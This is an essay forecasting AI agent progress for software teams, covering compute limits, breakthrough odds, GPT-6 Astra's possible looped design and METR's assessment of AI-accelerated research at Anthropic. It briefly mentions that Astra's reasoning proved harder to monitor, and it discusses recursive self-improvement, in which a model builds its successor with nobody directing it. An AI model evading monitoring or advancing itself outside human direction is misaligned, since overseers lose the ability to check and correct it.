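The effect on models would probably be smaller than that sounds. If the whole world, not only the United States, lost 30% of the new chips in a year when total computing power would otherwise have grown 2.6 times, computing power would grow 2.1 times instead. By the Llama slope, a training run that shrank in proportion would lose about three weeks of progress. Several years of pauses would add up to a much larger loss.

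The Los Angeles Times' *AI stock selloffs fuel fears Big Tech's best quarters are over* (2026) reported in October that AI companies have spoken of a need to slow development so that they can manage it safely. A short pause would hardly be noticeable in a team's work. If the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, a two-week pause would leave it about 7% shorter than it would otherwise have been, which is less than the measurement error. A year-long pause across all the leading laboratories would outweigh every other limit on this list, and trend lines cannot predict whether one will happen.

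Governments can restrict a finished model much faster than they can slow development of the next one, as the export controls on Claude Fable 5 showed in June.

### From the laboratory to the team

A laboratory that has trained a better model still has to decide to release it and find enough chips to run it. Finding the chips can take longer than deciding to release. Nesov points out in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that a very large model needs the newest servers to run at a reasonable speed and price. A laboratory without enough of them has to limit use or charge more.

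Demand makes this worse. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while global capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure rests on rough proxies, such as Google's traffic, but even the 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents that Epoch measured later is less than half the estimated growth in demand. Epoch expects customers who want the best models to pay more, and everyday users to move to smaller models that soon match today's best.

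Some users switch models without choosing to. Providers limit heavy use on flat monthly plans. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes how ChatGPT picks a model for each question and how Anthropic began to offer its smaller Sonnet model by default. A team disappointed by a new release should first check which model its tool was using.

OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. Stories from laboratory staff about how agents have changed their jobs are evidence of what is possible, but few customers could pay for the same amount of use.

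A new model may also improve most at something the team doesn't need. GPT-6 Astra took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September with 166 points, two ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. On Epoch's software engineering version of the index, it was three points behind.

Teams that run open-weight models on their own machines wait longer for improvements. In October, Epoch put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the leading closed models on cybersecurity. The gap in ordinary programming may differ, but the open-weight Kimi K3 scored less than half as high as Claude Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode 2.0.

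Customers see progress in jumps even when a laboratory improves smoothly, because models are released at intervals. Suppose a laboratory's best internal model doubles its time horizon every 4.3 months, and the laboratory releases a model every four months, each one two months after it became the best internal model. Customers are two months behind on release day and six months behind just before the next release, so the laboratory's time horizon is between 1.4 and 2.6 times as long as theirs. Each release nearly doubles the time horizon available to customers, after four months without change. If the laboratory holds back one release, customers wait eight months and then get a model with 3.6 times the time horizon of their previous one.

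The team's break-even point makes the steps look even larger. If the team breaks even at a success rate of two thirds, as in the earlier example, it still does better by hand after a rise from 50% to 59%, but a rise from 60% to 68% makes the agent worth using.

The delay also means that customers would keep receiving better models for several months if the laboratories stopped improving them today. A strong release next spring would therefore be little evidence that progress inside the laboratories was continuing, and a weak one might only mean that a laboratory could not afford to run its best model for everyone.

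The dates below are rough judgements of when each limit could first slow down the models that a team can use.

| Source of progress | Likely limit | Earliest date | Sign to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips for training | Leading laboratories can't keep increasing their share of the world's supply | 2028 | Their computing power grows no faster than the world's |
| Longer training runs | Runs reach about nine months | 2027 | Longer waits between new base models |
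| Borrowed money | Lenders refuse new deals | Early 2027 for prices, about 2028 for ability | Companies cancel or postpone data centres |
| More reinforcement learning compute | It already costs about as much as pretraining | Already reached | Smaller gains between releases built on the same base model |
| Practice tasks | Quality control, and work that no program can grade | Already reached | Test scores rise while reviewers accept no more of the code |
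| More compute per answer | Demand grows faster than capacity | Already reached | Higher prices, tighter limits, smaller default models |
| Freedom to build and release | Construction pauses, export controls, agreed slowdowns | Any time for a release, 2028 for construction | New rules on data centres or on access to models |

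## Judge the chance of a breakthrough

The limits in the table above all apply to methods that laboratories already use, and a breakthrough could make up for several of them at once. Nobody can predict when one will happen, but a forecaster can count how often breakthroughs have happened and ask what a new one would have to provide.

### How often breakthroughs have come

Perhaps two advances in the past 20 years clearly broke the trend in AI. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that identified objects in photographs, showed how much better such networks became when they trained on graphics chips. From 2018, OpenAI's GPT models showed that pretraining on ever larger amounts of text kept paying off. Two in 20 years is a rate of 0.1 a year. If breakthroughs arrive independently and at a steady rate, then:

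chance of at least one = 1 − exp(−rate × years)

For six months, this gives a chance of 1 − exp(−0.1 × 0.5), or about 5%. This estimate depends on what else belongs on the list.

| Advances counted | Number in 20 years | Chance in six months | Chance in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, large-scale pretraining | 2 | 5% | 18% |
| The same, plus reasoning models | 3 | 7% | 26% |
| The same, plus the transformer | 4 | 10% | 33% |

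Reasoning models probably belong on the list, because the best models' rate of gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled around the time they arrived. Still, in the summer of 2025 a forecaster could reasonably have called them a somewhat above-average year's progress. The case for the transformer is weaker. The GPT models are transformers, and the design's advantage over its predecessor grew with scale, so listing it separately from large-scale pretraining counts much of the same gain twice. That leaves the middle row, which puts the chance of a breakthrough in the next six months at about 7%.

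The rate is very uncertain because it is based on only two breakthroughs in 20 years. The true rate could be as low as one every 56 years or as high as one every three years, so the chance of a breakthrough within six months could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. Starting the count at AlexNet, in 2012, raises the original estimate from 5% to 7%, but starting with a success biases the estimate upward.

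Both advances on the short list depended on hardware. AlexNet needed graphics chips, and large-scale pretraining needed thousands of them linked together for months. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling" and notes that progress in algorithms tends to go with access to computing power. If he is right, a breakthrough is more likely while laboratories are still building much larger machines than after that growth slows.

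Leading models gain about 0.55 units of ability a year. Ho and colleagues estimated from Meta's Llama models that ability rises by 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural log of effective compute. At that rate, bringing forward one extra year of progress takes exp(0.55 / 0.168), or about 26 times as much effective compute. A method that only made training cheaper would have to cut the cost by 96% to do the same. Reasoning models avoided this requirement by adding a new ability instead of making an existing one cheaper to achieve.

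Even a breakthrough of that size would not remove the need for review. At METR's 4.3-month doubling time, an extra year of progress would multiply a 12-hour time horizon by about seven, to 83 hours. With the slope used earlier for Claude Opus 4.6, the chance of success on an eight-hour task would rise from 56% to 80%, so the agent would still fail one in five of these tasks.

Most advances that look enormous inside a lab turn out to be part of the trend, so a forecaster shouldn't raise the trend line for every promising idea. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and rumours attributed the result to a major advance in grading work that no program can check. Google DeepMind did about as well, probably without that advance. Sixteen months later, METR was still finding models weaker at work that needs judgement.

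New methods also take time to reach customers. Pachocki says that in mid-2023 OpenAI got the first results that convinced it reasoning models could be scaled up, and the company released o1 in September 2024. Competitors can take even longer. Anthropic took about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release to match OpenAI's chatbots. If such delays are typical, a breakthrough that customers will use next summer has already happened inside a laboratory, and outsiders may not have heard of it.

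### What current methods may lack

Critics of scaling argue that it will not produce some abilities. For anyone using an agent as a junior engineer, the most important of these is learning on the job. A new engineer who takes down the staging server by running two migrations at once learns not to do it again. A deployed model's weights don't change as it works, so each session starts with the same model, plus whatever text the harness adds to its context.

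Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made this objection in 2025, as did Andrej Karpathy and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Other sceptics point to different gaps. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2025 that models generalise much worse than people do and that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, thinks models trained on text lack an adequate picture of the physical world. All of these arguments predate the models of 2026, so it makes sense to check them against recent results before relying on them.

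In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer said that a language model has already learned, and asked whether real intelligence requires it to keep learning. Brockman considers where a memory is stored a detail. He cares whether the whole system adapts to its user, and he finds that letting a model write notes to itself "goes unreasonably far". He recalls that two years ago people thought models would need extremely long contexts, the text a model can take in at once. Shorter contexts and a scratchpad turned out to handle much of what was needed.

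OpenAI has since built more of this into its harness. When a long session filled the context, Codex used to summarize the earlier work, and each summary could lose details such as why a fix had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, Codex can keep notes across contexts, and the model can search the earlier text, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Storing lessons this way is cheap. A team that records 20 lessons a week, at 50 tokens each, has 52,000 tokens of notes after a year. At Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens, reading them all once costs about 52 cents. The agent has more trouble recognising which lesson applies, or that one is out of date. OpenAI's staff spent much of 2026 writing instruction files that show models how the company does things, and Brockman says a number of those files now make Astra's work worse. He takes this as a sign that the model can find better methods on its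 own. It also means that written memory needs upkeep that a human colleague's memory mostly doesn't.

The two sides disagree about whether an agent with good notes improves the way a person does, and a team could test that on its own code. The team would keep the model fixed and let the agent collect notes for three months, then give the same new tickets to that agent and to a fresh one that has only the repository. If the notes barely raise the success rate, the agent still can't learn on the job, and a method that let it do so would be very valuable. If the experienced agent does much better, good engineering can supply part of the missing ability without a breakthrough.

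Another candidate for a breakthrough is judgement about work that nobody can score automatically. Pachocki acknowledges that current algorithms generally improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than others. He still expects the next few years to bring jumps at least as large as recent ones. His company depends on that being true, but he also sees results that outsiders don't.

### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

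OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Brockman called it a "generational leap" and suggested that people might one day see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Astra is a good candidate if any release of 2026 should count as a breakthrough, but its case shows how little outsiders can establish about whether a release is one.

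OpenAI credits years of research and "big bets" in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model do what people intend). Brockman told Stratechery that Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. He declined to discuss Astra's architecture.

Two days before the release, The Information reported that Astra used a looped transformer (also called recurrent depth), which passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing each token. Pachocki responded on social media that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means how many operations must run one after another to produce the next token.

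That statement neither confirms nor rules out looping. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, the statement would fit an Astra with 200 separate layers, 100 layers that it runs twice, or 50 that it runs four times. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...* that Pachocki and several colleagues said they had limited how far the model uses looping, which comes close to confirming it. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, considers looping highly likely but still unconfirmed. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, though Pachocki attributes the trend to causes other than architecture.

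### How a looped transformer works

The basic idea dates from 2018. A simple recent example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026 with 22 layers. It produces a token in four steps:

1. The model converts each token of the input into a long list of numbers.
2. The 22 layers process those numbers in order. Each layer has its own weights and lets every token draw on the tokens before it.
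3. An ordinary transformer would now predict the next token. Nanbeige sends the output of layer 22 back into layer 1 and runs all 22 layers again.
4. After the second pass, the model predicts the next token, and the process repeats for the one after.

The model therefore does 44 layers' worth of processing with 22 layers' worth of weights. This saves memory but not computation, because running 22 layers twice takes about as much work as running 44 once. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass added too little to justify the extra computation.

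The Information likened OpenAI's method to the one used in Huginn, a 2025 research model with 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn has two opening layers, four layers that it loops, and two closing layers. At the start of each loop, the looped layers receive their own previous output and the output of the opening layers, which preserves information about the original input. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training, so whoever runs the finished model can choose how many to use. With 32 loops, the model runs 132 layers in total, including the opening and closing ones. It can also stop early once another loop barely changes its prediction.

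Huginn's scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, levelled off after about eight loops, but its scores on school mathematics and short programming problems kept rising for longer. In other experiments that Raschka describes, looping hardly changed how much information a model could store but improved its multi-step reasoning, which may explain the difference.

This makes looping another way to use inference compute, by doing more work before each token instead of writing out more steps. Huginn can both loop and write out more steps.

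Whether looping saves compute depends on how the models are compared. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka gives a more useful example, SMELT, a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary models with about the same compute per token, number of parameters and working memory. SMELT ran the middle half of the layers twice and made the model narrower to offset the extra passes. It estimates that the looped version needs 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss.

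By the Llama slope, a saving of that size is worth one to three weeks of progress at the usual pace. A 90% saving would be worth about eight months, less than the extra year set as the bar above. Raschka calls looping "just a tiny architectural tweak" and thinks better training methods and data account for most of Astra's gains. The main reason for doubt is that looping may help more in larger models. SMELT's largest models had 54 billion parameters, and in an earlier study of a related design, looping did worse than the ordinary transformer in the smallest models but often did better in larger ones. The transformer's own advantage also looked modest in small experiments.

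### A leap on some tests, a step on others

Astra's most striking gains are on questions that a model must answer without writing out any reasoning. It matched or beat GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, on 33 of 37 benchmarks run this way. The gains averaged 19.5 percentage points but were very uneven.

| Test, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
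| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 54% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

GPT-5.6 Sol came out between these two models, so Astra did not make the whole gain in one step. The gains also shrink when models can reason at length. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI reports 95.0% for Astra and 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the advance, then, is that Astra can solve problems without writing out the long reasoning that earlier models used. For a software team, this may reduce token use more than it helps solve harder tickets.

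ARC-AGI-3 did show a large gain with reasoning allowed. It puts a model in small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. OpenAI's launch page lists 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports two sets of scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* because the harness made a great difference. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

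| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score is 37 points higher in the special harness, which preserves its reasoning, than in the other one. Preserving the reasoning also makes the effort setting almost irrelevant, presumably because the model no longer has to work out the rules again from its notes. OpenAI's note about the special harness appears only on Astra's score, so the jump from 7.8% to 99.9% may overstate how much the model itself improved. Astra's 62.7% in the other harness is still a very large gain, and ARC Prize calls it a step change.

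The result also bears on the argument about missing abilities. Astra learned the rules of games it had never seen, using fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, and kept track of them in a shorthand it made up. That is learning on the job, at least within a single task. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize points out, while an engineer's first months have neither.

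On broad measures, Astra looks like an ordinary step. Its launch page gives it 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many kinds of task, against 60.9 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On a new version of the index released a few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra and Fable 5.1 equally at 53, six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of tasks turned Astra's clear loss to Fable 5.1 into a tie, and its negligible gain over GPT-5.6 Sol into a substantial one. Astra matched Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task, which may matter more to a buyer than either score.

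In September, Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which equals about seven weeks of progress at recent rates. Its coding results vary as much as its other results. OpenAI reports that Astra gained about 21 points over GPT-5.6 Sol on both Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, and its own database migration tasks. On DeepSWE, another software engineering benchmark, Astra gained 1.4 points. It scored 53.3% on the main set of FrontierCode 1.1, level with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.

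### Why outsiders can't separate scale from architecture

Astra differs from its predecessors in several ways. OpenAI used more chips, trained the model heavily on using computers, and may have added looping. OpenAI's pretraining loss had also been falling unusually fast since February. Each of these could produce a better model, and OpenAI hasn't published the parameter count or training compute.

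Answers given without written reasoning seem to be the best place to look for evidence of looping, because that is where looping adds computation. A rough measure is how long a person would need for tasks that a model gets right half the time without writing anything down. This is about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and probably 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, although the Astra estimate assumes that the model would score zero on longer tests that don't exist yet.

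Extra depth could explain a gain of that size. Among open-weight models, each 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers goes with roughly a doubling of this measure. At that rate, doubling GPT-5.5's depth would raise the measure from 3 minutes to about 19. But the open-weight models differ in ways besides depth, and reusing layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Better pretraining could also explain the gain. Pachocki reports that as pretraining improves, OpenAI's models become much smarter even without written reasoning.

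The pattern of gains doesn't settle it either. If looping improves reasoning but not stored knowledge, the largest gains should come on puzzles with many steps. The gains on chess and ARC-AGI-2 fit that prediction. But scores barely improved on Sudoku, which also takes many steps, and rose 25 points on graduate-level science, which depends heavily on knowledge. A larger model should improve at both knowledge and reasoning.

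To answer the question, OpenAI would have to train two large models on the same data with the same compute, one looped and one not, and publish the results. If it doesn't, results from other laboratories may offer a clue. If an ordinary transformer trained at a similar scale reaches Astra's scores without written reasoning, looping was not essential. If much smaller looped models do so first, looping probably mattered a great deal.

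The answer affects how far ahead a team can plan. Gains from a 100,000-chip run should continue as long as laboratories can keep building bigger machines. Gains from an architecture that other laboratories can copy would spread quickly to cheaper models but might not happen again. But counting Astra as a fourth breakthrough in 20 years, alongside reasoning models, would raise the chance of another within six months only from about 7% to 10%.

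## Allow for AI speeding up its own development

Progress could also speed up without a breakthrough or faster growth in compute, if models take over part of the research. Laboratory staff already use coding agents to write experiments, watch training runs and make practice tasks. This lets them try more ideas in a month, so they finish the next model sooner, and that model helps them more with the one after. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement, or RSI, for the extreme case, in which a model builds its successor with nobody directing it. No laboratory has done this, but a forecast for next year has to allow for partial automation, and most of the good evidence about that comes from one company.

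### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and reported on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team was equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. They held about 15 interviews and studied training compute, staff surveys, code output and benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

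The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the website Globaia, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since. METR estimates the ratio of the new pace to the old at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as it would have made in two years at its old pace.

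METR based its overall conclusion partly on evidence it could not publish. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Anthropic's training compute grew, but METR is confident that faster growth in compute caused none of the acceleration. METR had the company's compute records, so this finding deserves more weight than estimates by outsiders who lack them.

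METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a multiplicative scale, AI alone would then make progress about 2^0.8, or 1.7, times as fast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that fed METR's findings into its own model, uses the same figure. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. One possible cause, suggested by nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic adopted the reasoning recipe about a year after OpenAI. But 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that a one-time catch-up, a hiring spree or a single research advance can't easily explain why the faster pace has lasted.

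Anthropic's staff told METR that the models mostly assist people and do little important research by themselves, though there are early signs of that changing. The staff who developed Mythos Preview reported no significant help from AI in April, so the help may have become significant only over the summer, when Anthropic's researchers could use Mythos and its successors.

METR also looked for anything that might halt progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, ideas for better algorithms, or compute for training and experiments, and found no significant bottleneck. This is a little surprising, because people at AI laboratories and their suppliers had complained earlier in the year about the quality of practice tasks. Either Anthropic has solved that problem or it isn't yet slowing the company down. METR has little confidence in its finding, because its view changed several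 times as it received more detailed information.

### How much of this can outsiders check?

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. They do, and METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, arguing that explaining what drives the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

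Anthropic's earlier statements show why an outside check was useful. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly two years of progress in one year, where AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below a doubling, though Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says in the latest filing for its stock-market listing that it has now crossed its own threshold.

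The published benchmark result has weaknesses. Alternative methods of analysis give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR added other developers' models to the trend, the speedup fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have trailed its rivals before October 2025, in which case part of its acceleration was catching up. Alternatively, METR suggests that the rivals' earlier models may have been better tuned to these benchmarks, which would make the older trend look too steep and the change in pace too small.

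Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, for an unrelated reason. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which would have brought a one-off jump, and that the rest of the trend has steepened much less. METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can increase its total compute steadily and still see its scores jump when it puts a large share into one run. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That may be true, but a reader who can see only the scores has good reason to take 1.4 seriously.

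The result also depends on models that customers can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz acknowledges that without the internal models, someone could argue that Anthropic's progress stepped up once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, though he does not accept that reading. Still, a team lead who buys access to released models may have seen little sign of the faster pace so far.

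Most of the people who worked on METR's assessment came to believe in the doubling, but METR reports considerable uncertainty and disagreement among them. They were also unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader, less clearly defined work. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, so the finding applies best to a software team's well-tested tickets.

The index could also understate progress. 80,000 Hours reports that improvement in Anthropic's scores on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, even though AI began to solve famous open mathematics problems in 2026. Those benchmarks may have become too easy.

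### Why more code doesn't bring equally fast research

Anthropic measures how much of its research its models do. It divided the work into 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to repairing a broken training run, and had Claude rate each one every month on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). At the level just below full automation, the model takes a general request and does most of the task, and a person approves the result. The share of work at this level rose from 1% in March 2026 to 12% in May and 26% in August, according to Globaia. No part of the work was fully automated.

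Anthropic compared a model's ratings of its own contribution with ratings by its staff. The two matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time. The model's ratings therefore seem about as good as human ones, though the staff may share the model's biases.

A quarter of the work is a lot to reach in five months, but it does not make research a quarter faster. The gain depends on how long those tasks used to take and on what the staff now have to wait for. Similarly, Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. The company's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

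Even if coding really became eight times faster, other work would limit the benefit. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and the other half goes on choosing questions, waiting for experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. The same week's work now takes:

0.5 + 0.5 / 8 = 0.56 weeks

That is a speedup of about 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the speedup would be only 2, because the other half of the work would remain. Epoch AI's map of 62 research and engineering tasks at laboratories suggests that such work does remain. AI already leads on writing and reviewing code, but people still decide what to work on, how to allocate compute and what to release.

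Thomas Kwa argues for a higher figure in a note for METR titled *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. The calculation above assumes that researchers do the same work in the same proportions as before. In practice they write more code when coding takes less effort, including code for experiments they would once have skipped. One researcher told METR that the company had found promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked.

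A simple way to allow for this is to assume that the researcher still spends half her time on coding and gets eight times as much code, but that each extra piece is worth less. If the value of the next piece halves whenever the total doubles, the extra code adds 0.5 × ln(8), or about 1.04, to an original output of 1. Her output roughly doubles, which is slightly more than the 1.8 times she gets by sticking to her old work and far less than eight times.

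Staff at Anthropic report much larger speedups. In informal polls and interviews, those who used the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Under the first calculation, a speedup of 12 would mean that everything AI can't speed up, including meetings, took at most 40 minutes of an eight-hour day before AI, which is hard to believe of most jobs.

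METR finds these reports difficult to interpret. It had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size and question framing (METR, 2026). METR (2026) also surveyed people about the value AI added to their work, and its own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects they had in mind its earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

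### From faster researchers to faster progress

To double the pace of AI progress, staff must speed up by far more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI ability grows with effective compute, and researchers can speed up only the part of that growth that comes from algorithmic efficiency.

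By the earlier estimates of past gains, training compute supplies about 2 doublings a year and efficiency about 3.3, using Epoch's guess of a tenfold yearly gain, for a total of 5.4. To double that total to 10.7 without compute growing faster, efficiency would have to double 8.7 times a year, 2.6 times as often as before. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times as often.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and AI help doesn't give them more chips. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so with the same chips, the rate at which researchers find better methods rises with the square root of labour. A fourfold increase in labour only doubles that rate. To find better methods 2.6 times as fast, staff would need to work about 6.8 times as fast. The table applies the same assumptions to other speedups and to a case in which efficiency normally grows threefold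 a year.

| Speedup of the staff's work | Pace of progress, if efficiency normally grows tenfold a year | Pace of progress, if it normally grows threefold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (only coding is faster) | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 times (staff's own estimate) | 2.5 times | 2.1 times |

So if coding alone became eight times faster, progress would speed up by only 10 to 20%. METR's twofold estimate holds only if what the staff report is roughly right. Cotra takes this agreement as mild support for both numbers. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR relied partly on the same interviews and polls, and because the assumption that labour and compute matter equally is one of convenience, which nobody has checked by measurement at Anthropic.

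The fourfold speedup in the middle row matches a figure from the spring, when Anthropic reported that staff thought Mythos made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that, taken literally, this would be as if every technical employee could think, write and hold meetings four times as fast, and judged that very unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, and has since said he was seriously wrong.

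A faster pace is also harder to sustain than to reach, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner and each further improvement takes more work. Anthropic used to offset this by hiring, but it can't hire much faster than it already does, so AI would have to help more every month just to hold progress at twice the old rate. Cotra therefore thinks labour needs to speed up by closer to tenfold than sevenfold today, though she considers the figure very uncertain.

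### A single step up, or a pace that keeps rising

METR's data fit two accounts of what comes next. In the first, AI sped up Anthropic's work once, and progress continues at about twice its old rate. According to Globaia, 2027 would then bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. In the second, each better model speeds up research further, and the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years' worth of progress in 2027, or possibly more. The group's six forecasters now all expect a superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027, but they call their analysis highly preliminary.

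The two accounts differ less over the next six months. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, those six months bring a year of progress at the old rate. If the pace instead rises smoothly from today's twofold rate, fast enough to bring four and a half years of such progress over the next twelve months, the first six months bring about a year and a half. The second six months bring the other three years, as the pace passes eight times the old rate. Six months from now, the team lead would struggle to tell from their own tests which account was right, because results from 30 tickets are so noisy.

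Most teams have no reason to plan around the larger numbers yet. The assessment covers one developer, and METR's trend for all developers became 1.4 times as fast. At that pace, six months brings about as much progress as eight months did before, a difference well within the error of the earlier projections.

Anthropic has also begun to slow itself down. In an essay published on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment first. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. If such a model arrives every six weeks, as the training dates of Models 2 to 4 roughly suggest, that research would have to use the previous model about a third of the time.

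Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, because the company is the only source for both the old date and the new one. The article also points out that Anthropic's products have stayed on schedule. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 followed in early November. Starting pretraining in January should have little effect on what customers can use in the spring, because a new base model needs months of training and testing before release.

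## Combine the evidence and check it against past forecasts

A team lead now has several conflicting forecasts for the spring. The time horizon doubles every seven months on METR's trend since 2019 and every 4.3 months on its trend since 2023. Growth would be faster still if other laboratories matched Anthropic's recent pace. How much weight each forecast deserves depends partly on how accurate earlier ones were, and enough of those can now be checked.

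### Forecasts that were too slow

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon any model would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The leading model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the longest horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

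She had started from the trend since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours, and added a little in case recent progress was faster. Her median implied a doubling every six months or so. About two weeks later, METR published its new task suite, on which the doubling time for models since 2023 was 4.3 months. At that rate, five hours in late November 2025 becomes about 40 hours by the end of 2026, the top of her range.

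Her revision may have overcorrected. METR can't measure such long horizons reliably, but according to press coverage of its November update, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. Both figures are close to what the 4.3-month trend predicted and well short of 100 hours.

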